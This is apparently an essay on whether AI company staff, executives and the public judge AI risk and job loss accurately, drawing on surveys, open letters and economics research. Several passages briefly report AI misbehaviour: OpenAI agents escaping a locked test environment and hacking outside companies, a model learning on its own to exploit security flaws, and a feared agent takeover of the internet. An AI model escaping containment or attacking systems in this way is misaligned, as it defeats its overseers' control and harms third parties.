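In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 long interviews. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, the engineers got more done with AI and could take on work outside their usual expertise. They also worried about losing their skills, working less with colleagues and losing their jobs. These are ordinary personal concerns that a translator or an illustrator might share.

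The worry about jobs had some basis, at least for people who had not yet been hired. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the companion to the expectations study, reports that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. Zhou (2026), in the newsletter summary *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, writes that the share fell from 27% to 9%. A survey of current staff leaves out the graduates who would have filled those posts.

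Evidence about insiders' views on catastrophic risk comes mostly from public statements. The largest is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

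Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes several events in the few months before the letter. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. In June the company called for a way for countries to coordinate a pause in AI development, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Some of the signers may have been reacting to events at their own companies.

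It's hard to say what share of the workforce signed. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on frontier models. The signers are a tiny fraction of everyone at these companies, but could be a sizeable fraction of the people who build the models.

It's also hard to tell how frightened the signers are. They asked only for the means to slow down, which people can want as a precaution without expecting a disaster. Signing was also fairly safe, since senior executives signed and OpenAI itself backed the idea in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Critics have, however, accused some who call for restraint of self-interest. Staff who didn't sign may have been unworried or may have wanted something much stronger.

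Earlier warnings were riskier to make. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter about the treatment of staff who raise concerns. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they alleged companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety. If the allegation was right, public statements from that period understate how many employees were worried.

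Staff have also protested about how people use AI, a separate fear from losing control of it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

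Some people inside the companies do fear extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that many people who build AI worry it could severely damage or destroy humanity, and that Anthropic insiders had publicly warned this could happen this decade. But "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Asking every employee of a frontier AI company the extinction question from the 2023 survey of researchers would give a better estimate.

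### Do insiders see further?

One explanation for the staff's high expectations is that they use stronger models sooner. Anthropic's employees have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before the public knows they exist. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist and a co-author of both October studies, told reporters that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. On this view, its staff have already seen changes that other workers will see later.

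Their working lives are unusual. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer produces eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025.

Most managers outside AI companies have seen little change from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. An executive with that experience and an engineer who works with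 AI agents all day could both reason sensibly and still reach very different conclusions.

Early access to unreleased models doesn't fully explain why employees expect more from AI. If it did, they should also have rated today's AI more highly than the public did, and they mostly didn't. They may have answered with publicly available models in mind. Or they may expect AI to keep improving because they have watched one generation of models replace another up close.

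Early access fits the figures on time saved better, because here the groups were describing the present. Employees were more than twice as likely as other people who use AI at work to say it cut the time a task took by at least three-quarters.

If insiders are simply ahead of the public, the public's expectations should move towards theirs as better tools spread. There is slight evidence of this already. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. But the growth implied by the median answers barely moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

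### Or is their own work unusually easy for AI?

The other explanation is that AI company staff generalise from work that happens to suit AI very well. A programmer can run code and see at once whether it works. A computer can also mark millions of attempts automatically, which makes it easy to train AI on code. Nobody can mark a school's new discipline policy or a firm's decision to enter the Brazilian market this way.

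This distinction is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability.

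*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, partly supports them. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is another limit, since even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

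The public's answers also varied by type of work. Sina reports that people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to take over the smallest share of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected more. Part of the gap between Anthropic's employees and the public must therefore come from Anthropic employing many programmers and very few lorry drivers. A fairer test would compare its programmers with programmers at a bank who have the same tools.

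Still, the gains at Anthropic go beyond code. Wilmers and colleagues found that salespeople were each closing more sales and the company was processing more contracts per person. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence than comparing keen users with reluctant ones. Selling software and reviewing contracts are ordinary office jobs, but Anthropic has rebuilt its working practices around AI to a degree that few hospitals or town councils could copy in four years.

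### What do informed outsiders expect?

Forecasters outside the companies offer a useful comparison, although they have answered different questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) in 2047.

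Those dates are much later than Anthropic's 2030, but beating strong professionals in *every* such occupation is a far harder test than making one great discovery, or even than doing 80% of the work at one AI company. A person could consistently agree with the 91% and also answer 2050. The panel also gave its forecasts in April and May, before the summer's disclosures.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas disagree with insiders more directly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they note that people in the AI industry commonly predict such growth, but call growth of 10% or more extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they say would already be massive. They are still "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already under way. They doubt that growth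 will follow as quickly because they expect new capabilities to reach the economy only after long and unpredictable delays.

Moll and Imas accept much of what AI company staff believe about capability but reject what staff think will follow from it. The public mostly does the reverse, expecting less capable AI but linking it to unemployment much as the staff do. Even so, the public's median growth forecast, 5.4%, is much closer to the economists' than to the staff's. The public and the economists reach similar forecasts for quite different reasons, which a survey that asked only about growth would have missed.

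The economic evidence so far doesn't show whether insiders or sceptics are right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on American jobs and productivity still appeared small, and that most firms were using it lightly or not at all. Sceptics would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks Anthropic is a year and a half ahead of everyone else.

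### Who joins, and who ran the survey?

Both explanations assume that working at an AI company shapes what people expect, but many employees had high expectations of AI before they arrived. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the ideas his team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone who had spent years on those questions probably expected enormous change before he joined the company and could use its unreleased models.

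Recruits join Anthropic for different reasons. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a mixture of true believers, effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The IPO hopefuls wanted to own shares when the company went public. A believer and an IPO hopeful might both predict explosive growth, but the believer might dread it while the IPO hopeful expects to profit from it. To find out whether the job itself changes people's views, Anthropic would have to survey recruits in their first week and again a year later.

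Not all employees answered, either. Anthropic had about 3,000 in late 2025, according to Entrepreneur. If it had at least that many in August 2026, no more than 45% took part, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

The expectations study is also a company's study of its own staff. Anthropic sells AI, and a finding that the people closest to the technology expect it to transform the economy is good publicity. Employees also know what their employer believes, which may influence their answers. Two academic economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, co-wrote the study, although Korinek also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. The study gives its wording and methods in some detail and repeatedly states that the staff's answers are not company forecasts. The gap between 91% and 39% is far too large to be explained by employees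 trying to please their employer, but its exact size may not be the same at OpenAI, Google or Meta.

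## Do commercial incentives make people less worried?

Dana keeps most of her savings in her employer's shares. If she came to think the company's work might well end in disaster, she would have to resign, or stay and think less of herself. Both would be painful, which may be partly why she has never read the case for catastrophic risk.

According to the argument that money makes people less worried, those whose income, wealth or standing depends on fast AI progress have an easier life if they believe that progress is safe. They can't believe this just because it suits them, so they look for reasons, and they find them by testing bad news more strictly than good news. Each judgement seems sensible at the time, but on this account, after a few years of such judgements they worry less than the evidence warrants.

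Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one would like to be true. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they welcome, but whether they *must* believe one they don't. By these standards, people can accept almost any claim about the future of AI that they like and reject almost any that they dislike.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed the double standard in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who thought this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who thought it meant they were healthy.

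In *Mindful Economics* (2016), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that people value some beliefs for their own sake, much as they value possessions, because it is pleasant to feel hopeful or to think oneself decent. People protect these beliefs by avoiding awkward information or explaining it away. But false beliefs also lead to bad decisions, so we would expect people to distort a belief most when it is very comforting and being wrong would do them little harm.

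Dana's opinion about catastrophic risk fits that description well. One engineer's view hardly changes whether a catastrophe happens, so if one does, she will suffer just as much whether or not she expected it. Meanwhile, believing the risk is low comforts her every day. But if she were wrong about her own code, she would spend a weekend fixing it. She could therefore be realistic about software while judging poorly whether her industry is dangerous.

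Denial can also spread. In *Groupthink* (2013), Bénabou modelled organisations in which one person's denial makes things worse for the others. If a worker's colleagues ignore a danger and carry on, the danger grows. Facing it then becomes more painful for her, so she has more reason to ignore it too.

Incentives can also make people more worried. An AI safety researcher's salary and standing depend on AI being dangerous, so she may be too quick to accept evidence that it is.

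Motivated reasoning also differs from lying. An executive who calls her models safe may have persuaded herself that they are, or she may privately think otherwise. An anonymous survey or leaked emails could reveal a lie, but not motivated reasoning, because an executive who has persuaded herself will say the same thing in private as in public.

### Evidence from outside AI

Experiments can separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of who chooses to have one. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of volunteers read the same file about a motorcycle accident and negotiate damages, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver being sued. When they knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, 6% failed. The researchers assigned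 the roles at random, so the difference arose because knowing their side changed how people read the evidence, not because different kinds of people chose each side.

In real professions the gaps can be large, but their causes are less clear. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of those written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest. Money may have swayed the writers, but tobacco companies could also look for scientists who already agreed with them, just as AI companies can when they choose their staff.

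### Are experts at companies calmer than academics?

A 2024 Pew Research Center survey found that 63% of AI experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities. This is consistent with the incentive argument, but the gap is much smaller than the one between male and female experts. Gender alone probably doesn't explain the difference between employers, because the share of men would have to be about 30 percentage points higher at companies than at universities to produce it.

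Universities also aren't free of commercial incentives. A professor may consult for AI companies, depend on them for grants or computing power, and hope they will hire her students. And "private company" covers everything from a frontier AI company to an insurer with a small data team. Both problems would tend to shrink the measured gap, so eight points could understate the real effect of money. The gap could also exist because people who like AI are more willing to take commercial jobs working on it.

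Field also asked experts where they worked, and his industry respondents' answers don't form a consistent pattern. The table shows average agreement, out of 5, for industry respondents and academics.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Calmer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | Industry |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | Industry |
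| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | Industry |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | Academics |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | Academics |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | Academics |

The last row doesn't fit the incentive argument well, because people whose pay depends on fast progress should resent anything that slows it down. Perhaps engineers in industry have seen what happens when a company ships software without enough testing. But the sample is too small to justify a detailed explanation of these gaps. Every industry average is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that only about 14 industry respondents rated the statements, alongside roughly 55 academics. With groups of that size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 0.7, and the largest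 in the table is 0.43. The gap on whether catastrophic risks are overstated would have nearly disappeared if two of the 14 had given answers two points lower.

Field's figures are therefore compatible with industry experts being noticeably calmer than academics, noticeably more worried, or the same.

### Executives who warn about their own products

Several heads of AI companies are among the people most alarmed about AI, at least in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if financial incentives made people less worried.

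Anthropic's seven co-founders have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the company's October filing for a stock-market listing to report that each owned about 1.4% of the company. Each stake could be worth twice as much after the listing. On paper, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost each founder about $1.4 billion.

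One of the seven is the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked outside companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

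His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

His rivals Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

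On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with more detailed proposals, including a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that these limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

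On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

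None of them offered to stop. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

This suggests a better version of the incentive argument. An executive's fortune depends on her company carrying on, whether or not AI is safe. She can think AI is terribly dangerous and still want the company to carry on, as long as she also believes that the company is unusually careful or that stopping would achieve nothing. If money biases executives, the bias is likely to show in those beliefs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could kill everyone, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

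### Why would they ask for limits?

People with a commercial stake in AI who warn about its risks may simply be worried. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so his fears can't have begun as a way to promote the company. They have also grown stronger as his stake has grown, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial incentives simply made people less worried.

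Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's worry comes second to commercial ambition, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Oddly, Altman passes this test because he did delay going public, yet Karpf trusts him less than Amodei. Postponing a share sale may be a sacrifice or a sensible response to a bad year.

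Amodei says he is building something he fears because somebody worse would build it otherwise. He argues that if careful companies gave up, AI would end up in the hands of authoritarian governments, whereas a careful company at the front can set an example that others have to follow. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in copying those practices. He also admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the whole field.

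This could all be true, but it is also very convenient. Every company except the most reckless can truthfully say that a worse one would take its place. If they all act on that thought, they all keep racing. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a similar trap for any firm that uses AI. A firm may want people to keep making its important decisions, but fierce competition can force it to hand them to AI because its rivals have already done so. So the leaders of a company that races ahead may be frightened and unbiased, but see no way out on their own.

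More cynical observers see the warnings as advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Amodei published an essay in January about AI handing humanity "almost unimaginable power", and Quartz wrote that it also read as a "positioning statement".

If fear helped sell shares, though, we would expect to find it in Anthropic's share prospectus. After a close reading, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". This is striking because investors can sue over risks left out of a prospectus, so companies tend to list them generously. The warnings haven't won over politicians either. In October, Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability. Advertising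 may still explain some of the tone, and it might work better on recruits than on investors, but it is a poor explanation for the whole campaign.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies want rules that protect them from competition, a form of regulatory capture. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

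In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Because they were the frontier, he said, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks accused them of seeking, in return, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace their ordinary legal liability for harmful products. In November he added that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A small firm that adapts models for its customers can't spread those costs over billions of dollars in sales.

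The companies have a reasonable answer to the dare. If one slows down alone, it loses ground to the others and the danger remains. If several agree to slow down, they may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. The companies have also slowed down a little on their own. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model for six weeks, and Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check how far either delay set the company back.

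Sacks's point about small firms depends on whom the law would cover. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards. A law that exempted small firms would mainly burden companies trying to reach the frontier, which is where the charge of regulatory capture is strongest. The effect of a speed limit is harder to predict, because it could preserve the leader's position by slowing everyone or let rivals catch up while the leader waits.

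People who want strict regulation have made a similar charge. Karpf thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants to make compulsory. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while working inside the company. If they earned far less than the staff beside them, he argues, they would soon apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Although Sacks wants fewer rules and Karpf wants tougher ones, both distrust companies that draft rules for themselves.

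The companies may also have seen moderate rules as a way to avoid harsh ones. Berkowitz notes that the September proposals came 51 days before the midterm elections, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

None of this shows that the executives are insincere. In the economist Bruce Yandle's example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their whiskey sales. An executive can have both kinds of motive. A self-interested proposal can also still be a good one. That applies to Sacks's ideas as well as Amodei's, since venture capitalists also have money at stake in how governments treat AI.

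### When worry is expensive

People can voice sincere worries without giving anything up, so it makes sense to look at what they did when acting on those worries required a sacrifice.

Anthropic's filing appears to conflict with its chief executive's essays. In September Amodei wrote that companies should let AI improve itself "very carefully, if at all". In October, by Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that this kind of self-improvement was its core business plan and that it would lose to rivals without it. In November Amodei asked for a law to limit it. These positions are consistent if he thinks a limit is useful only when it applies to every company. They also mean that Anthropic will keep pursuing self-improvement, despite its worry, until a government steps in.

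Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they want the money for themselves. They still have a financial incentive, because the more they earn, the more they can give to good causes. They also have an incentive to protect their power over the company. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing.

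OpenAI's lobbying has sometimes conflicted with its public statements. In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license the makers of powerful AI. A month later the journalist Billy Perrigo revealed in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Brockman, who co-wrote November's call for limits, helped in 2025 to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. Someone can honestly support regulation in general and oppose a particular law, but a company that publicly asks for rules and then lobbies against them should expect people to give more weight to the lobbying.

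Employees don't always agree with their employer. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, publicly supported it. Those who still held shares in their companies were supporting a bill that the companies said would slow their work.

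A few people have risked a fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, but OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept them. His case shows that some people will insist on being free to criticise a company despite having a large stake in it. We can't infer from it how a stake affects most people, because Kokotajlo had worked on AI risk before he joined and wasn't a typical employee.

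Leaving doesn't always turn out to be a financial sacrifice, either. All seven of Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, and the company they started has made them billionaires.

The research lacks a study that follows the same people as their financial stakes change. Anthropic's stock market listing would be a good opportunity for one. Researchers could survey employees anonymously about catastrophic risk while their wealth is tied up in the company, and again after they have had a chance to sell their shares. If those who sold most became more worried than colleagues who kept their shares, that would be some evidence that holding shares had made them less worried. However, they might have sold because they were growing more worried. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which employees may sell first.

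## Are people more worried when AI can do their own job?

Few people own shares in an AI company, but most have a job or depend on someone who has one. If closeness to AI makes people worry, the effect should be easiest to find among workers whose tasks AI can already do.

American workers in general have become much more worried. Since 2017 the polling company Gallup has asked them whether they fear that technology could make their job obsolete. In August 2026, 27% did, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). That is the highest figure so far and about double the 13% of 2017, according to a Malaysian news report on the poll (Awani, 2026, *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi*). However, Gallup interviewed only 507 workers. If the previous year's sample was about as large, the true rise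 could have been from about two to twelve points.

Figures from other polls range from 18% to 71%, depending mainly on whose job the question is about and what period it covers. The table draws on a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*; Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job*; an earlier Gallup poll described in LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement*; and the June Pew Research Center survey that McClain and Park reported.

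| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | Technology is likely to eliminate their own job within five years | 18% of workers |
| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | They are concerned about AI taking their own job in 2026 | 23% of adults |
| Gallup, August 2026 | They worry that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% of workers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | They worry that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job | 53% of adults |
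| Pew, June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years | 71% of adults |

The lowest and highest figures measure expectations, not worry. Verasight's 23% would be about 32% among people who work. The Reuters/Ipsos question also includes people who feel safe themselves but have an anxious spouse, and people tend to expect AI to affect others more than themselves.

The change has been sharpest among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. In Gallup's August poll, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 feared their job could become obsolete, compared with about a fifth of older workers. A separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI, including its effect on jobs, had cooled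 most among young adults.

Some of this worry may be about the job market in general. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) suggests that fear of AI may be lowering Americans' confidence even if AI isn't taking their jobs yet. A weak job market could also increase fear of AI, since people whose friends can't find work may blame AI. To find out whether exposure itself matters, researchers have to compare people whose jobs AI can do with people whose jobs it can't.

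### What 81,000 interviews found

The largest such comparison is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). In December 2025, an AI interviewer built by the company asked 80,508 Claude users about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's researchers then compared what people said about their work with how exposed their occupations were, measured as the percentage of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude, according to the company's usage records.

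The researchers had Claude infer from the transcripts what each user's occupation was and whether they feared for their job. Nobody had asked the users about either directly. Claude coded someone as describing a job threat if they said that AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their role, or was likely to do so soon.

The share of people describing a threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in exposure. People in the most exposed quarter described a threat three times as often as those in the least exposed. Software engineers, for example, were more worried than primary-school teachers.

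Workers in a job where people use Claude for half the tasks were only about 6.5 percentage points more likely to describe a threat than workers in a job where nobody uses it. This small difference is consistent with the tripling if few people in the least exposed jobs raised the subject. For example, if 3% of them did, the figure for the most exposed quarter would be 9%.

Early-career respondents were much more likely to worry than senior ones. They also seemed to be getting less out of AI. Among those who mentioned who gained from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

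Worry had a U-shaped relationship with how much AI sped up people's work. People whom AI had slowed down were relatively likely to describe it as a threat. Among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the speedup, so those who had gained the most time were also very worried. They may have wondered whether their employers would still need as many workers. The worry among people whom AI had slowed down is more surprising. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but feared that its spread would make work harder to find. This could happen if their customers found AI useful even though they didn't.

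The study has serious limits, many of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers only people with personal Claude accounts who chose to take part, so it leaves out everyone who avoids AI. Someone who didn't mention losing their job may still have been worried about it. Claude's guesses could also be wrong. One clue to a person's occupation was the last thing they had used a chatbot for, so a teacher who had just fixed a website might have been recorded as a programmer. Random mistakes like that would make the slope look too shallow. But if Claude more readily interpreted vague remarks as fear of replacement when they came from programmers, the slope would look too steep.

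Anthropic later fixed some of these problems in its Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026. The company asked Claude users directly about their jobs and linked about 9,700 people's answers to records of how they used Claude. Early-career workers were again the most worried about losing their jobs, and they also thought AI could do the largest share of their work. People with at least 15 years' experience put that share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and an understanding of context, which take years to acquire.

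This suggests that young workers may worry more partly because they are more exposed. Exposure scores for whole occupations can't show this, because a trainee lawyer who summarises documents gets the same score as a partner who calms clients.

Even among these users, only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of the whole sample.

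### Daily users worry less

Claude users can't show how people who avoid AI feel, so Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to run a survey of the general population, called the Public Record. In November and December 2025, 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over picked the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 possible harms from AI and rated how worried they were about each. Job loss ranked highest, with 64% at least somewhat worried.

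Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. However, worry was nearly ten points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high-school education. Anthropic takes this as a sign that workers more exposed to AI worry more, because the work of highly educated people overlaps more with what AI is doing. But education is a rough proxy for exposure. Surgeons, for example, are highly educated, yet their work isn't very exposed to AI.

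The gap between 54% and 70% also isn't quite a comparison between two kinds of worker, because the non-users may include retired people, who have no job to lose but can worry about their grandchildren's jobs.

AI users worry less than non-users, even though workers in exposed jobs seem to worry more and are more likely to use AI. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. In a group of 200 workers, 100 use AI.

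| Invented group | People | Share worried | Number worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed job, doesn't use AI | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| Exposed job, doesn't use AI | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Unexposed job, uses AI | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Exposed job, uses AI | 80 | 60% | 48 |

About 65% of people in exposed jobs are worried (72 of 110), compared with about 56% of those in unexposed jobs (50 of 90). But AI users are less worried than non-users, at 56% compared with 66%. In this example, having an exposed job adds 20 percentage points to the share of people who are worried, whether or not they use AI, and using AI goes with a share 20 points lower, whatever the job. Dana, who writes code and uses AI every day, is in the last row. Her group is exactly as worried as the people in the first row, who have unexposed jobs and don't use AI.

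The simple comparisons also understate each difference by half. Exposed and unexposed workers are only about ten points apart overall, because most exposed workers use AI, and users are less worried. The same pattern might explain why Reuters/Ipsos found about the same level of job worry among people with and without degrees. In that poll, half of graduates used AI regularly, compared with 34% of other people. If graduates' jobs are also more exposed, the effects of exposure and use would partly cancel out.

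Invented numbers can only show that the two findings are compatible. The Public Record covers people's occupations and their use of AI, so Anthropic could test whether real workers follow this pattern. It would need to publish how worried daily users and non-users are *within the same occupation*.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

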